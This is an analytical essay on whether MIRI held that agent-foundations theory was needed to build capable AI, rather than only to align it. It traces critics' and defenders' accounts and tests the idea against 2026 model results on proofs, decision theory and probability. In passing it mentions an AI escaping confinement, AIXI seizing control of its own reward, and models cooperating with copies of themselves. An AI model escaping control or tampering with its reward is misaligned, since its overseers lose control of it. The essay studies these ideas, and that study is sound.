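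They might instead resemble probability theory. A programmer can build a network that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares found it quite plausible that a good theory of alignment would speed up AI in a similar way.

The fear therefore rests on the usefulness claim. Secrecy alone doesn't show this, because the capability-prerequisite claim would also be a reason for secrecy. But Soares added that the danger mattered less if deep learning was already on the brink of general AI, because MIRI's results probably wouldn't have time to affect capabilities. If the capability-prerequisite claim were true, deep learning couldn't be on the brink of general AI while the theory was still missing.

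He also gave reasons unrelated to speeding up AI. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas took time. Some of its researchers had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered, and reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism.

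### Whether there is a precise theory to find

Many of MIRI's critics in these years doubted that the theory MIRI wanted could exist. In 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote about what he called "realism about rationality", roughly the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory that someone could discover. He asked whether rationality is more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly and use to calculate what will happen, or more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists can define without learning how to design a successful organism.

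Demski replied that he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused after giving up that idea, and "AI safety work seems fairly hopeless while still so radically confused". His argument treats agent foundations as a prerequisite for alignment but doesn't depend on realism about rationality.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, stated the objection more exactly in 2020. He argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build further theories on. Rice and Manheim turned this into a definition, calling a theory *precise* if it can support two or more further levels of abstraction and *imprecise* otherwise. They suggested economics as an example, where a precise theory would start from individual preferences and lead, level by level, through trade and markets to inflation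 and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like a helpful analogy, which may be right about the case at hand but can't support another theory.

Shah thought an imprecise theory might help people understand reasoning better. He doubted they would learn anything important from it about aligning the systems companies were building, because too many uncertain steps separated the theory from those systems.

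The disagreement is about whether people can find a theory exact enough to help with alignment. Neither answer implies that companies need the theory to build powerful systems.

### Four arguments, all about safety

The four arguments that Rice and Manheim distinguished in 2022 sound alike unless someone states them carefully.

| Argument | What the research would provide | What happens without it |
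| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental utility | A better understanding of some topics that matter for safety | People lose something useful |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without exact equations | No hope of aligning AI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI | No hope of aligning AI |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | No hope of aligning AI |

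Deconfusion, precise specification and prediction are strict versions of the alignment-prerequisite claim. Incidental utility, the idea that the research merely does some good for safety, is weaker than any of the five claims. Wei Dai made an argument of this kind when he wrote that decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures might cause AI systems to fail.

Rice and Manheim also wrote out the conditions under which this research is promising, leaving aside incidental utility. In symbols, they are

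S ∧ ¬L ∧ (I ∨ (F ∧ U) ∨ R)

In the formula, S means that AI safety matters, L that research on making machine learning safe is promising, and I that even an imprecise theory would help people align AI. F means that someone can find a precise theory of rationality, U that people can use it to align AI, and R that someone can find a theory that predicts any agent. None of these claims depends on whether people can build capable AI without such a theory.

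This is fairly good evidence that no capability argument was circulating among the people involved. Bensinger, Shah and John Wentworth, who between them had defended and attacked the research from several directions, commented on Rice and Manheim's draft. However, Rice and Manheim were collecting arguments about safety, so they might have missed someone who valued the theory mainly as a route to powerful AI.

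*Why Agent Foundations?* explains the strong claims of researchers who think that nobody is likely to make substantial progress on alignment without first answering basic questions about agency. It illustrates their reasoning with a deliberately simple plan to train a system on examples that people have labeled "good" or "bad". The labels may be wrong in ways the system can exploit. Even if they are perfect, the system may learn to pursue something that merely matched them in training, much as the network in Yudkowsky's tank story learned to recognize the weather. In both cases the system is good at getting what it pursues, although the people who trained it had no theory of agency.

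Critics could accept that confusion is dangerous and still question MIRI's case for deconfusion research. Ngo argued that work on making machine learning safe also reduces confusion, and might do so better than MIRI's research. Cognitive psychology might also help. If so, aligning AI requires some kind of understanding, but it may not require the kind MIRI was pursuing.

### Building one agent and predicting all of them

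Precise specification and prediction both require an exact theory, and Demski was the first to distinguish them. Rice and Manheim explained the difference with a predicate, P(x), which means that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how the AI system x will act.

- Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced system: ∃x P(x).
- Prediction requires a theory that makes P(x) true of every system: ∀x P(x).

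People who want only to build one system they understand can choose a design that suits their theory, but predicting every system means dealing with whatever companies build, including networks that nobody designed to be understood.

Rice and Manheim found no researcher at MIRI who had argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to think MIRI was attempting it. Rice and Manheim also suggested that Dewey's 2017 doubts could be about either kind of theory. Outside MIRI, Wentworth did want to predict arbitrary agents. He compared his intended theory to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without calculating its behavior from the quantum mechanics of its molecules. That calculation is possible in principle but hopeless in practice.

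The claim that a theory of good reasoning can predict how every capable system behaves is close to the embodiment claim, because the theory can do this only if it describes something all those systems do. A company could still build such a system without knowing the theory, just as people built steam engines before statistical mechanics existed.

Precise specification is easier to mistake for a claim about capability, because it is about building things. In 2020 Demski wrote that he expected "at some point we will be able to build agents from the ground up". Using C and A for a capable and trustworthy system, and T for one whose builders had solved the theory first, he was saying roughly that such a system is possible:

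∃x (C(x) ∧ A(x) ∧ T(x))

The capability-prerequisite claim is about every system:

∀x (C(x) → T(x))

A powerful network trained without the theory would refute the claim about every system but not Demski's. He said the theory would be enough to build an agent, which doesn't mean people need it.

The mistake is easy to make because "we will be able to build agents" suggests that nobody can build them yet. That was true in 2020 of building agents "from the ground up", which Rice and Manheim used to mean that the operators have a good idea of how the system reasons internally, and that even a person trained to look for security flaws can be confident it is aligned. But a listener who forgets the words "from the ground up" could take the sentence to mean that nobody can build a capable agent until the theory is finished.

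The mistake was even easier to make because Demski referred to Yudkowsky's 2006 remark about building a rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands. Someone who read the two remarks together would think Demski was saying that the theory is enough and that Yudkowsky was saying it is necessary.

Critics who attacked precise specification mostly didn't make this mistake. Shah doubted that anyone could find a theory exact enough. Rice and Manheim took Dewey to be arguing that even an exact theory might be too cumbersome for practical systems. They pointed out that this implies the theory will come too late to matter if companies build general AI before it is ready. That objection assumes, as MIRI did, that companies can build general AI first.

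### What MIRI thought it had failed to explain

Soares had already admitted in the 2018 update that he and MIRI's other senior staff had "never been particularly good at explaining what we're doing and why". He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers, tried to work out the motives behind them and badly misunderstood those motives. He apologized that his papers hadn't made clear what he was confused about before he wrote them. He then announced that explaining the research would no longer be a priority.

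Yudkowsky later made a similar admission on Twitter. He guessed that people still hadn't understood the idea behind agent foundations, and described it as "finding a coherent target to try to get into the system by any means". He added that deep learning might be one of the means.

On this description, a capable system might come from deep learning, and people would need the theory only to decide what it should aim for. This is strong evidence against the capability reading of his later views, but weaker evidence about 2014, because he was looking back. The emphasis also differs from 2017, when Soares told Taylor that he wanted designers to understand how their systems reason. A company could in principle train a well-chosen target into a network whose reasoning nobody understands. In 2018, however, Soares had doubted that training a system to pursue a target would produce one that actually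 pursues it, and MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent.

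## How later accounts merged the two claims

By 2023, companies were selling very capable language models trained by gradient descent, without the theory MIRI had wanted. People who had followed or argued with MIRI began to write about what it had believed. They relied largely on memory, old blog posts and one another's comments, and made little use of the wording of the 2014 agenda.

Four examples illustrate the range of later accounts. *Modeling versus Implementation* is a post by an agent foundations researcher who mostly uses theory to predict what superintelligent agents would do. Wei Dai reopened an old debate with Yudkowsky in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, wrote a critical history of alignment research in *What just happened* (2026). Clara Collier reviewed Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds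 It, Everyone Dies*, for *Asterisk* magazine.

| Account | What it attributes to MIRI | Evidence it offers | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Modeling versus Implementation* | It "intended to build principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory" | None, though the writer adds "as I understand it" | A plan |
| Dai | Around 2013 it planned "to build a world-altering Friendly AI" | A 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser | A plan |
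| Ngo | It thought aligning AI built without new insight was "probably infeasible", and so tried to justify building general AI itself | A comment by Dai | A form of the alignment-prerequisite claim, and a plan |
| Collier | Yudkowsky "didn't think deep learning had much potential" | His old blog posts | A forecast |

None of these accounts explicitly attributes to MIRI the claim that agent-foundations problems had to be solved before anyone could build capable AI. Readers can still conclude that MIRI claimed this, because it is easy to misremember a plan to build AI from a theory as a belief that nobody could build AI any other way.

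### A plan remembered as a necessity

According to *Modeling versus Implementation*, researchers close to MIRI hope to run their theories as code someday because of MIRI's own intentions. Demski, for example, seems to want to implement a version of updateless decision theory. The paper instead uses theory to predict what can go wrong. Nobody has to build AIXI to learn that such an agent would probably seize control of its own reward.

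A commenter turned the contrast into a scale, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People prove theorems about the exact code of their AI.
2. They prove or conjecture things about an ideal algorithm, and keep their code conceptually close to it.
3. The ideal inspires the code, but heuristics do much of the work.
4. The ideal is something like AIXI, which nobody could run, and people have only some reason to think real systems will resemble it.

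A team that wants to prove theorems about its code can't build its AI until it has the theory, because the theory is the design. This applies only to that team's AI, so other people can train a neural network in the meantime. The writer suspected it would be rather hard to invent a method that overtakes deep learning.

David Manheim, who in 2022 had helped Issa Rice sort the arguments for this research, replied that the sentence about MIRI was "not just misleading, but wrong". He described highly reliable agents as an eventual goal, much as a student taking high-school physics may hope to build rockets one day but know they have to learn more first. According to Manheim, MIRI's researchers didn't think Bayesian decision theory or transparent agents would necessarily work, and they didn't know what would.

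He is right about Bayesian decision theory. MIRI wrote the 2014 agenda because the usual theories of probability and choice break down for a machine inside the world it reasons about. The rest of his sentence is too harsh. Soares told Taylor in 2017 that he wanted designers to build systems that reason in transparent boxes. Later that year MIRI published a strategy that relied on some careful project to understand its system's inner workings and build a minimal aligned AI. MIRI may not have expected to be that project, but it wanted somebody to build AI this way.

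Dai's account is accurate for the period he was writing about. He originally wrote that MIRI had planned a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but softened the claim after discussing it with Taylor and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Taylor found him a source in which Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai remarked that this had been common knowledge on LessWrong only twelve years earlier, and that people now needed hard-to-find evidence to show it.

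It is less clear how long the plan lasted. In the comments on an earlier post in Ngo's series, also called *What just happened*, Dai wrote that more money from Open Philanthropy to MIRI in 2016 would have funded an attempt to build a self-improving Friendly AI. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai answered that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and that he knew of no clear retraction until much later. He added that Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push toward general AI.

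This is weak evidence about 2016, and Ngo wrote that Dai was probably overstating the plan. Yet in his next post, Ngo cited Dai's comment to support his own "understanding" that MIRI had tried to justify building general AI itself. Anyone who now cites Ngo for this is relying on Dai's comment, which was based on an old plan and a private conversation.

Even if Dai is right about 2016, his evidence shows only how MIRI meant to build AI. Ngo described solving agent foundations as the first step of MIRI's plan. He thought the plan therefore failed gracefully, because MIRI didn't throw money and computing power at something it didn't understand. Write M(x) for "MIRI builds x" and T(x), as before, for "the builders of x had solved the theory first". MIRI's rule for itself was

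∀x (M(x) → T(x))

The capability-prerequisite claim makes the same demand of every highly capable system, whoever builds it.

MIRI could follow its own rule and still expect others to build capable AI without the theory, and at least one person involved in its strategy discussions expected this. The 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published took place in the same year as the plan Dai criticized. In it, a participant explained why a project that cares about safety would choose an unusual design, and said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

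In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a researcher who had come to the field through Yudkowsky's writing around 2011 described a similar view. He had thought that AI research was speeding up and nobody could stop it, so theorists had to prepare the concepts that would let someone take a field "nearing AGI" and produce a minimal general AI able to shut down further AI research. This view assumed that the rest of the field would come close to general AI without the theorists' work. He now thinks the view had serious flaws.

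Taylor also remembered that when she worked at MIRI, its staff thought general AI was necessary for a pivotal act, such as melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI). She had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and someone told her the act had to be much bigger than that. A later reader could confuse this claim, that AI was necessary for changing the world's course, with a claim about what people need to know before they can build AI.

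### Words that fall away

A much simpler way to merge the two claims is to quote MIRI without "reliable" or other words that limit the claim to trustworthy systems. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, an early copy of the 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that to find a design that reliably pursues its objectives, people need "theoretical knowledge of how to design agents which reason well and behave as intended". Ending the quotation at "reason well" would turn this into a claim that people can't design good reasoners without the theory.

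Dai and Ngo don't make this mistake, since their arguments don't depend on the agenda's wording. Manheim was defending MIRI, but his comparison could lead readers to it. A person who knows no physics can't build a working Moon rocket, so the comparison suggests that people who lack the theory can't build AI. In Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue, people could launch rockets without the mathematics but needed it to aim them.

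### A method mistaken for a position

In 2015, Soares asked what MIRI would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The question was a way to find research problems, but it can be misread as a question about what stands between engineers and general AI. Ngo drew a different conclusion, quoting it as evidence that MIRI wasn't much guided by the aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities.

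But the question was only the first step of the method. Soares then filtered the resulting problems, and the agenda had left out topics that would help all AI developers alike. In the same 2015 post, MIRI said its program aimed to provide tools "to inspect and analyze smarter-than-human search processes before we deploy them". The 2018 dialogue is better evidence for Ngo's account, since Yudkowsky's stand-in repeatedly refuses to tie her research to particular uses.

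Ngo now favors agent foundations as a way to align the neural networks that companies will build whether or not they understand intelligence. He thinks MIRI and Christiano missed this possibility because they valued understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. That description fits Demski, who hoped to build agents from the ground up, and MIRI, which searched for a replacement for gradient descent. It fits Yudkowsky less well, since he later said that deep learning might be one way to get a coherent target into a system.

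One commenter pointed out that if conceptual progress is as powerful as Ngo hopes, it should speed up capabilities too. Ngo called this a deep gap that he would have to bridge, but he had an intuition that agent foundations helps alignment much more than capabilities. Soares and Fallenstein had made nearly the same bet in 2014. That bet concerns the usefulness claim, and people can disagree about it without anyone thinking the theory is a prerequisite for capable AI.

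### A forecast that failed

Collier wrote that Yudkowsky had been highly skeptical of neural networks for years, and credited him with admitting this was a mistake. In late 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, recalling that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had thought symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols according to rules, was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI.

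Someone else cited a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that old-style symbolic systems "will not yield general intelligence", even on a computer the size of the Moon. In January 2026 the commenter found the old Facebook exchanges, saw that he had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat his recollection as unreliable. This correction does not undermine Collier's more limited statement.

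The writer Gwern Branwen, who had also underestimated neural networks in 2008, described Yudkowsky's mistake as one of timing. Nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks then thought they were a very long way from general AI. Branwen understood Yudkowsky to believe that networks might work someday, and that this would be bad because they would be unsafe. On that reading, Yudkowsky got the date wrong but never claimed that neural networks could not work.

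Ngo keeps the two claims separate. He discusses what Christiano called "prosaic AGI", meaning general AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano's expectation, since the field has come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. That counts heavily against the forecast that understanding would come first. Ngo doesn't infer that the systems are safe, or that MIRI had called such progress impossible.

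Collier mainly complained that MIRI had changed its mind about the technology but not its conclusions about the danger. The most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human values and ways of thinking, which might make them easier to align than the machines Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. This objection is to MIRI's view of alignment, and it doesn't depend on a misreading. If a forecaster was wrong about how people would build AI, it is reasonable to ask whether his other conclusions relied on the same assumptions.

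Other critics question the field's value for alignment without bringing up capability. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses deep skepticism about "a bunch of abstract work on decision theory" as a route to alignment. In a comment on Ngo's earlier post, a mathematician whose work supplied the main result of an early paper in the field wrote that he saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the systems companies now develop. He considered it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, but disliked seeing anyone oversell it.

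### Forgetting that MIRI had expectations

Defenders of MIRI who cite the agenda's sentence about poorly understood heuristics quote it fairly, but some also suggest that MIRI had no real expectations about how people would build AI.

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, said something close to this when he answered the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would reach general AI. Yudkowsky had offered tentative guesses, some of which turned out wrong, but Sabien said none of this had mattered to the larger picture. Sabien cautioned that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority.

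MIRI's leaders expressed firm opinions about how AI would develop, so "agnostic" is too weak a word for what they wrote. Yudkowsky argued for his in a 2007 parable about arithmetic, and Soares argued for his in a 2015 forecast about a programmer from the future.

Yudkowsky still held such a view in 2021, when he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Ngo asked how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that they were "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought was close to Christiano's. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling-up of GPT-3, had argued in an unpublished document for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. Yudkowsky could hardly have conceded this without having a view of his own that the evidence counted against.

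In the stronger part of his reply, Sabien said that people often mistake MIRI's attempts to show how hard the problem is for predictions. People once assumed that any competent laboratory would keep a dangerous AI disconnected from the internet and let only a few trusted employees talk to it. MIRI argued that a sufficiently clever system would escape even then. Companies now routinely connect their systems to the internet, and some people say this proves MIRI wrong. On Sabien's account, critics made the same mistake about AI design. Yudkowsky argued that alignment would be hard even for an AI made of parts that its builders thoroughly understood, and critics thought he was predicting that builders would understand their AI.

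This probably explains some of the confusion. Someone can argue from the most favorable case without predicting that it will happen, and the argument, if it works, applies even more strongly to systems nobody understands. But this explanation can't account for the remarks about arithmetic or the future programmer, in which Yudkowsky and Soares said what they thought would or wouldn't work.

Sabien also borrowed a comparison from chess. It is easy to predict that Stockfish will win a game, even though it is hard to predict how the game will go. Similarly, someone can be wrong about the technology and still be right that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a failed forecast shows that AI is safe.

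However, it doesn't show that the forecasts were unimportant to MIRI's work. MIRI had limited time and had to guess which theory would apply to the systems people would build, which was partly why it had divided its time between two agendas. The expectation that people would understand their AI made agent foundations seem more worth working on than it does if large networks produce capable AI first.

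Some defenders go wrong because they joined late. Habryka objected to Dai's post, saying he had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade and remembered a different plan. He recalled them trying to make progress on alignment, build a research field, and help important decision-makers think more sanely. After rereading the old discussions, he was more willing to believe that people had seriously argued for just going and building a Friendly AI. He still saw an enormous difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI on how to use it. Dai was describing debates from before Habryka knew MIRI, so their memories conflict less than they first seemed to.

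MIRI has encouraged this mistake. In late 2025 it described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. Less than two years earlier, it had said more frankly that its original goal was to reach such AI as fast as possible. Readers who know only the later summary might think critics invented MIRI's interest in building AI.

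Some people who sympathize with MIRI still hold something like the old expectation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took MIRI's side against Dai in 2025 (he described his comment as about one-quarter devil's advocacy), wrote that in his view superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas". He thinks researchers are already finding those ideas, so he isn't saying that anyone has to finish MIRI's theory first, but he still expects insight to be the deciding factor.

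### Why MIRI moved on

MIRI has explained its change of direction several times without ever saying that it had been wrong about what capable AI requires. In December 2020, Soares said that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the research program MIRI had begun in 2017 to find an alternative to gradient descent, and that MIRI was regrouping and looking for other plans. MIRI had continued its agent-foundations work separately, so the program's failure was not a judgment on the four problems.

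Yudkowsky and Soares later came to feel that all their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says the organization expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI would still support some research, but it was more pessimistic about technical alignment work producing results in time.

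Manheim's explanation is that clearing up confusions went very slowly, and that once companies were developing large language models, MIRI no longer thought it could get to reliable systems soon enough. That fits the 2024 statement well, but it fits 2020 less well, because Soares then blamed the research itself. Dai thinks that MIRI gave up its plan to build AI mainly because it learned how hard alignment was.

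All of these explanations make sense only if powerful AI can arrive before the theory. Otherwise slow progress on the theory would have delayed powerful AI too, and MIRI would have had no reason to appeal urgently to governments. Yudkowsky has admitted that he underestimated neural networks, and Sabien that some of the guesses about technology were wrong, but neither retracted a claim that capable AI requires the theory. They can reasonably say that there was no such general claim to retract, but some of the individual remarks that led readers to think there was one, such as those in *Artificial Addition*, deserve a more specific correction than either man has given.

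Not all of MIRI's staff regard the research as a failure. In 2025 one employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because it had produced ideas that became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced almost nothing.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work on the theory of agents MIRI used to fund, wrote that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. She thinks they read too much into it. She defends the alignment-prerequisite claim, since she considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious attempt at alignment. She partly blames MIRI's own habits for its lack of success, such as paying too little attention to existing research in learning theory,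 complexity theory and control theory. She had been uncomfortable saying this while MIRI was paying her, though it had never pressed her to keep quiet.

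## What capable systems built without the theory settle

While people argued about what MIRI had believed, companies kept building more capable systems without the theory. By late 2026, these systems were a good test of some of the five claims but hardly tested others.

### Two results in mathematics

Mathematics is a fair place to test the claim that agent-foundations problems had to be solved before anyone could build capable AI. Logical uncertainty was the problem MIRI came closest to calling unavoidable, and anyone looking for a proof faces it, because they have to guess which ideas will work before knowing what follows from them.

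On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought he might be able to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the day after the announcement (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

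A person contributed a good deal to that proof, so a result from October is clearer evidence. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n³. Computer scientists had tried for decades to lower either exponent without success, and had built theory on the hypotheses that neither could be lowered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take time n<sup>1.9992</sup> and n<sup>2.9995</sup>.

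An internal Anthropic model found the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for average inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who then simplified and strengthened the result, had previously tried similar approaches without success.

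Nobody has a complete theory of logical uncertainty or decision-making, so neither achievement depended on one. In the second case, the model must have chosen many times which unproved idea to pursue, and it succeeded where specialists had not. That success is much stronger evidence than grandmaster chess without search, and it refutes the claim that agent-foundations problems must be solved before building highly capable AI, on any ordinary meaning of "highly capable".

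Someone could still argue that the theory becomes necessary at some higher level of capability. Mathematics is unusually easy to score because a computer can check a proof, and nobody can score the running of a government in the same way. But anyone making this argument needs a reason for choosing that level, and the success of training so far doesn't provide one.

The forecast that understanding would come before capability has also failed. To learn how a model reasons about decisions, researchers mostly ask it questions and look for patterns in the answers, much as psychologists do with people. Their reliance on this method suggests that the model's makers don't understand the algorithm it uses.

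### Predictors and copies

Most of these questions are variations on Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already there or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability p, then on average

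- taking one box yields 1,000,000p dollars;
- taking both yields 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars.

On this reckoning, taking one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 407 multiple-choice questions about agents that face accurate predictors or near copies of themselves. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked the answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right. Random guessing would get 40 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores.

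All 407 questions have objectively correct answers, so the result shows that the model can work out what follows from a situation or a theory. A philosophy student can do that without following any of the theories. Another 130 questions, which have no agreed answers, test which theory's advice a model favors.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked outright which decision theory is correct. Under this theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every copy of its decision procedure does. The fact that two companies' models chose MIRI's theory may not support the embodiment claim, because people have written a lot about the theory online and the models may be repeating an answer they learned from that text. *Every Major LLM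 Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Its pilot results suggest that models cooperate with copies of themselves less readily than they take one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, looked at what models do instead of which theory they endorse. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, told each one how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the scores, the models behaved very differently from one another:

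| Models | Response to the similarity score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70 percent of the time, at a score of 80 percent, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions at every level |

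The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. In their written reasoning, they often treated the score as a probability and calculated from it. Suppose each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gains 2 and the lone cooperator loses 1. Let p be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. If the other player does the opposite the rest of the time, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. If the other player defects the rest of the time, cooperating is still worth 2p − 1 but defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when p is above 1/2. Kundu and colleagues found that models made both assumptions, but made the second more often.

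That is the kind of reasoning decision theorists study, but the models didn't apply it consistently. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same relationship as a difference instead of a similarity, though wording shouldn't sway an agent that follows a theory.

Training can also change which theory a model favors. In the experiment on Kimi K2.6, researchers had the model play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with the payoffs above. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the ones that did better than the group. If k of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator scores (2k − 17)/15 and a defector scores 2k/15. A defector therefore always scores 17/15 of a point more than a cooperator,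 even though 16 cooperators would earn 1 point each and 16 defectors would earn nothing.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. When researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in this game, yes answers rose from 0 to 18 out of 20. But when they asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in the same game, yes answers stayed at 0.

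This is some evidence against the idea that a capable system must contain one stable core of good decision-making, but it doesn't refute it. The training may have changed what Kimi says about decision theory without much affecting how it plans. One reader who prefers functional decision theory also thought defecting was probably correct under that theory in that training setup, so the new behavior isn't clearly a mistake.

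### Probabilities for unproved statements

The evidence on logical uncertainty is less favorable. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved math problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to solve them all. Khaitan and colleagues removed the problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87.

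| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but the probabilities it gave implied that it would solve about 54. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and saying 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The probabilities still carried some information, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time.

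Choosing its own problems doesn't excuse the model's overconfidence. A forecaster whose 60 percent forecasts come true 60 percent of the time can use those forecasts to choose problems and still be accurate. A better excuse is that the model was predicting whether it would find a solution, which depends on its own persistence and skill as well as on mathematics. That prediction doesn't require knowing whether a conjecture is true, so it only indirectly tests the kind of probability MIRI's theory covers.

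*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit. If a model gives a stock a 60 percent chance of rising and a 50 percent chance of not rising, someone can sell it a bet on each outcome, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar collected models' forecasts about stock returns and computed the largest profit that such bets could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which got worse when the events had richer logical connections and could increase tenfold when the prompt included irrelevant details.

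MIRI's logical induction rules out only unlimited profits for traders, so one profitable set of bets doesn't violate it. Still, a good reasoner of this kind should eventually stop having trouble with logically connected events. A related test by Cooper and colleagues checks, for example, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. The best models still score well below perfect on it, though they have nearly mastered the decision theory questions.

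So a system can do important mathematics while stating probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit. This is compatible with a modest embodiment claim, because a model that was very bad at guessing which ideas would work could hardly have found the 3SUM algorithm. The stronger claim, that capable systems reason as an ideal theory describes, looks doubtful if we take the stated probabilities at face value. A defender can reply that the numbers a model writes down may differ from whatever guides its search, just as a good tennis player may be bad at estimating the speed of a ball. None of these experiments explains what happens inside the network, which we would need to know to settle the question.

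### Whether the systems deserve trust

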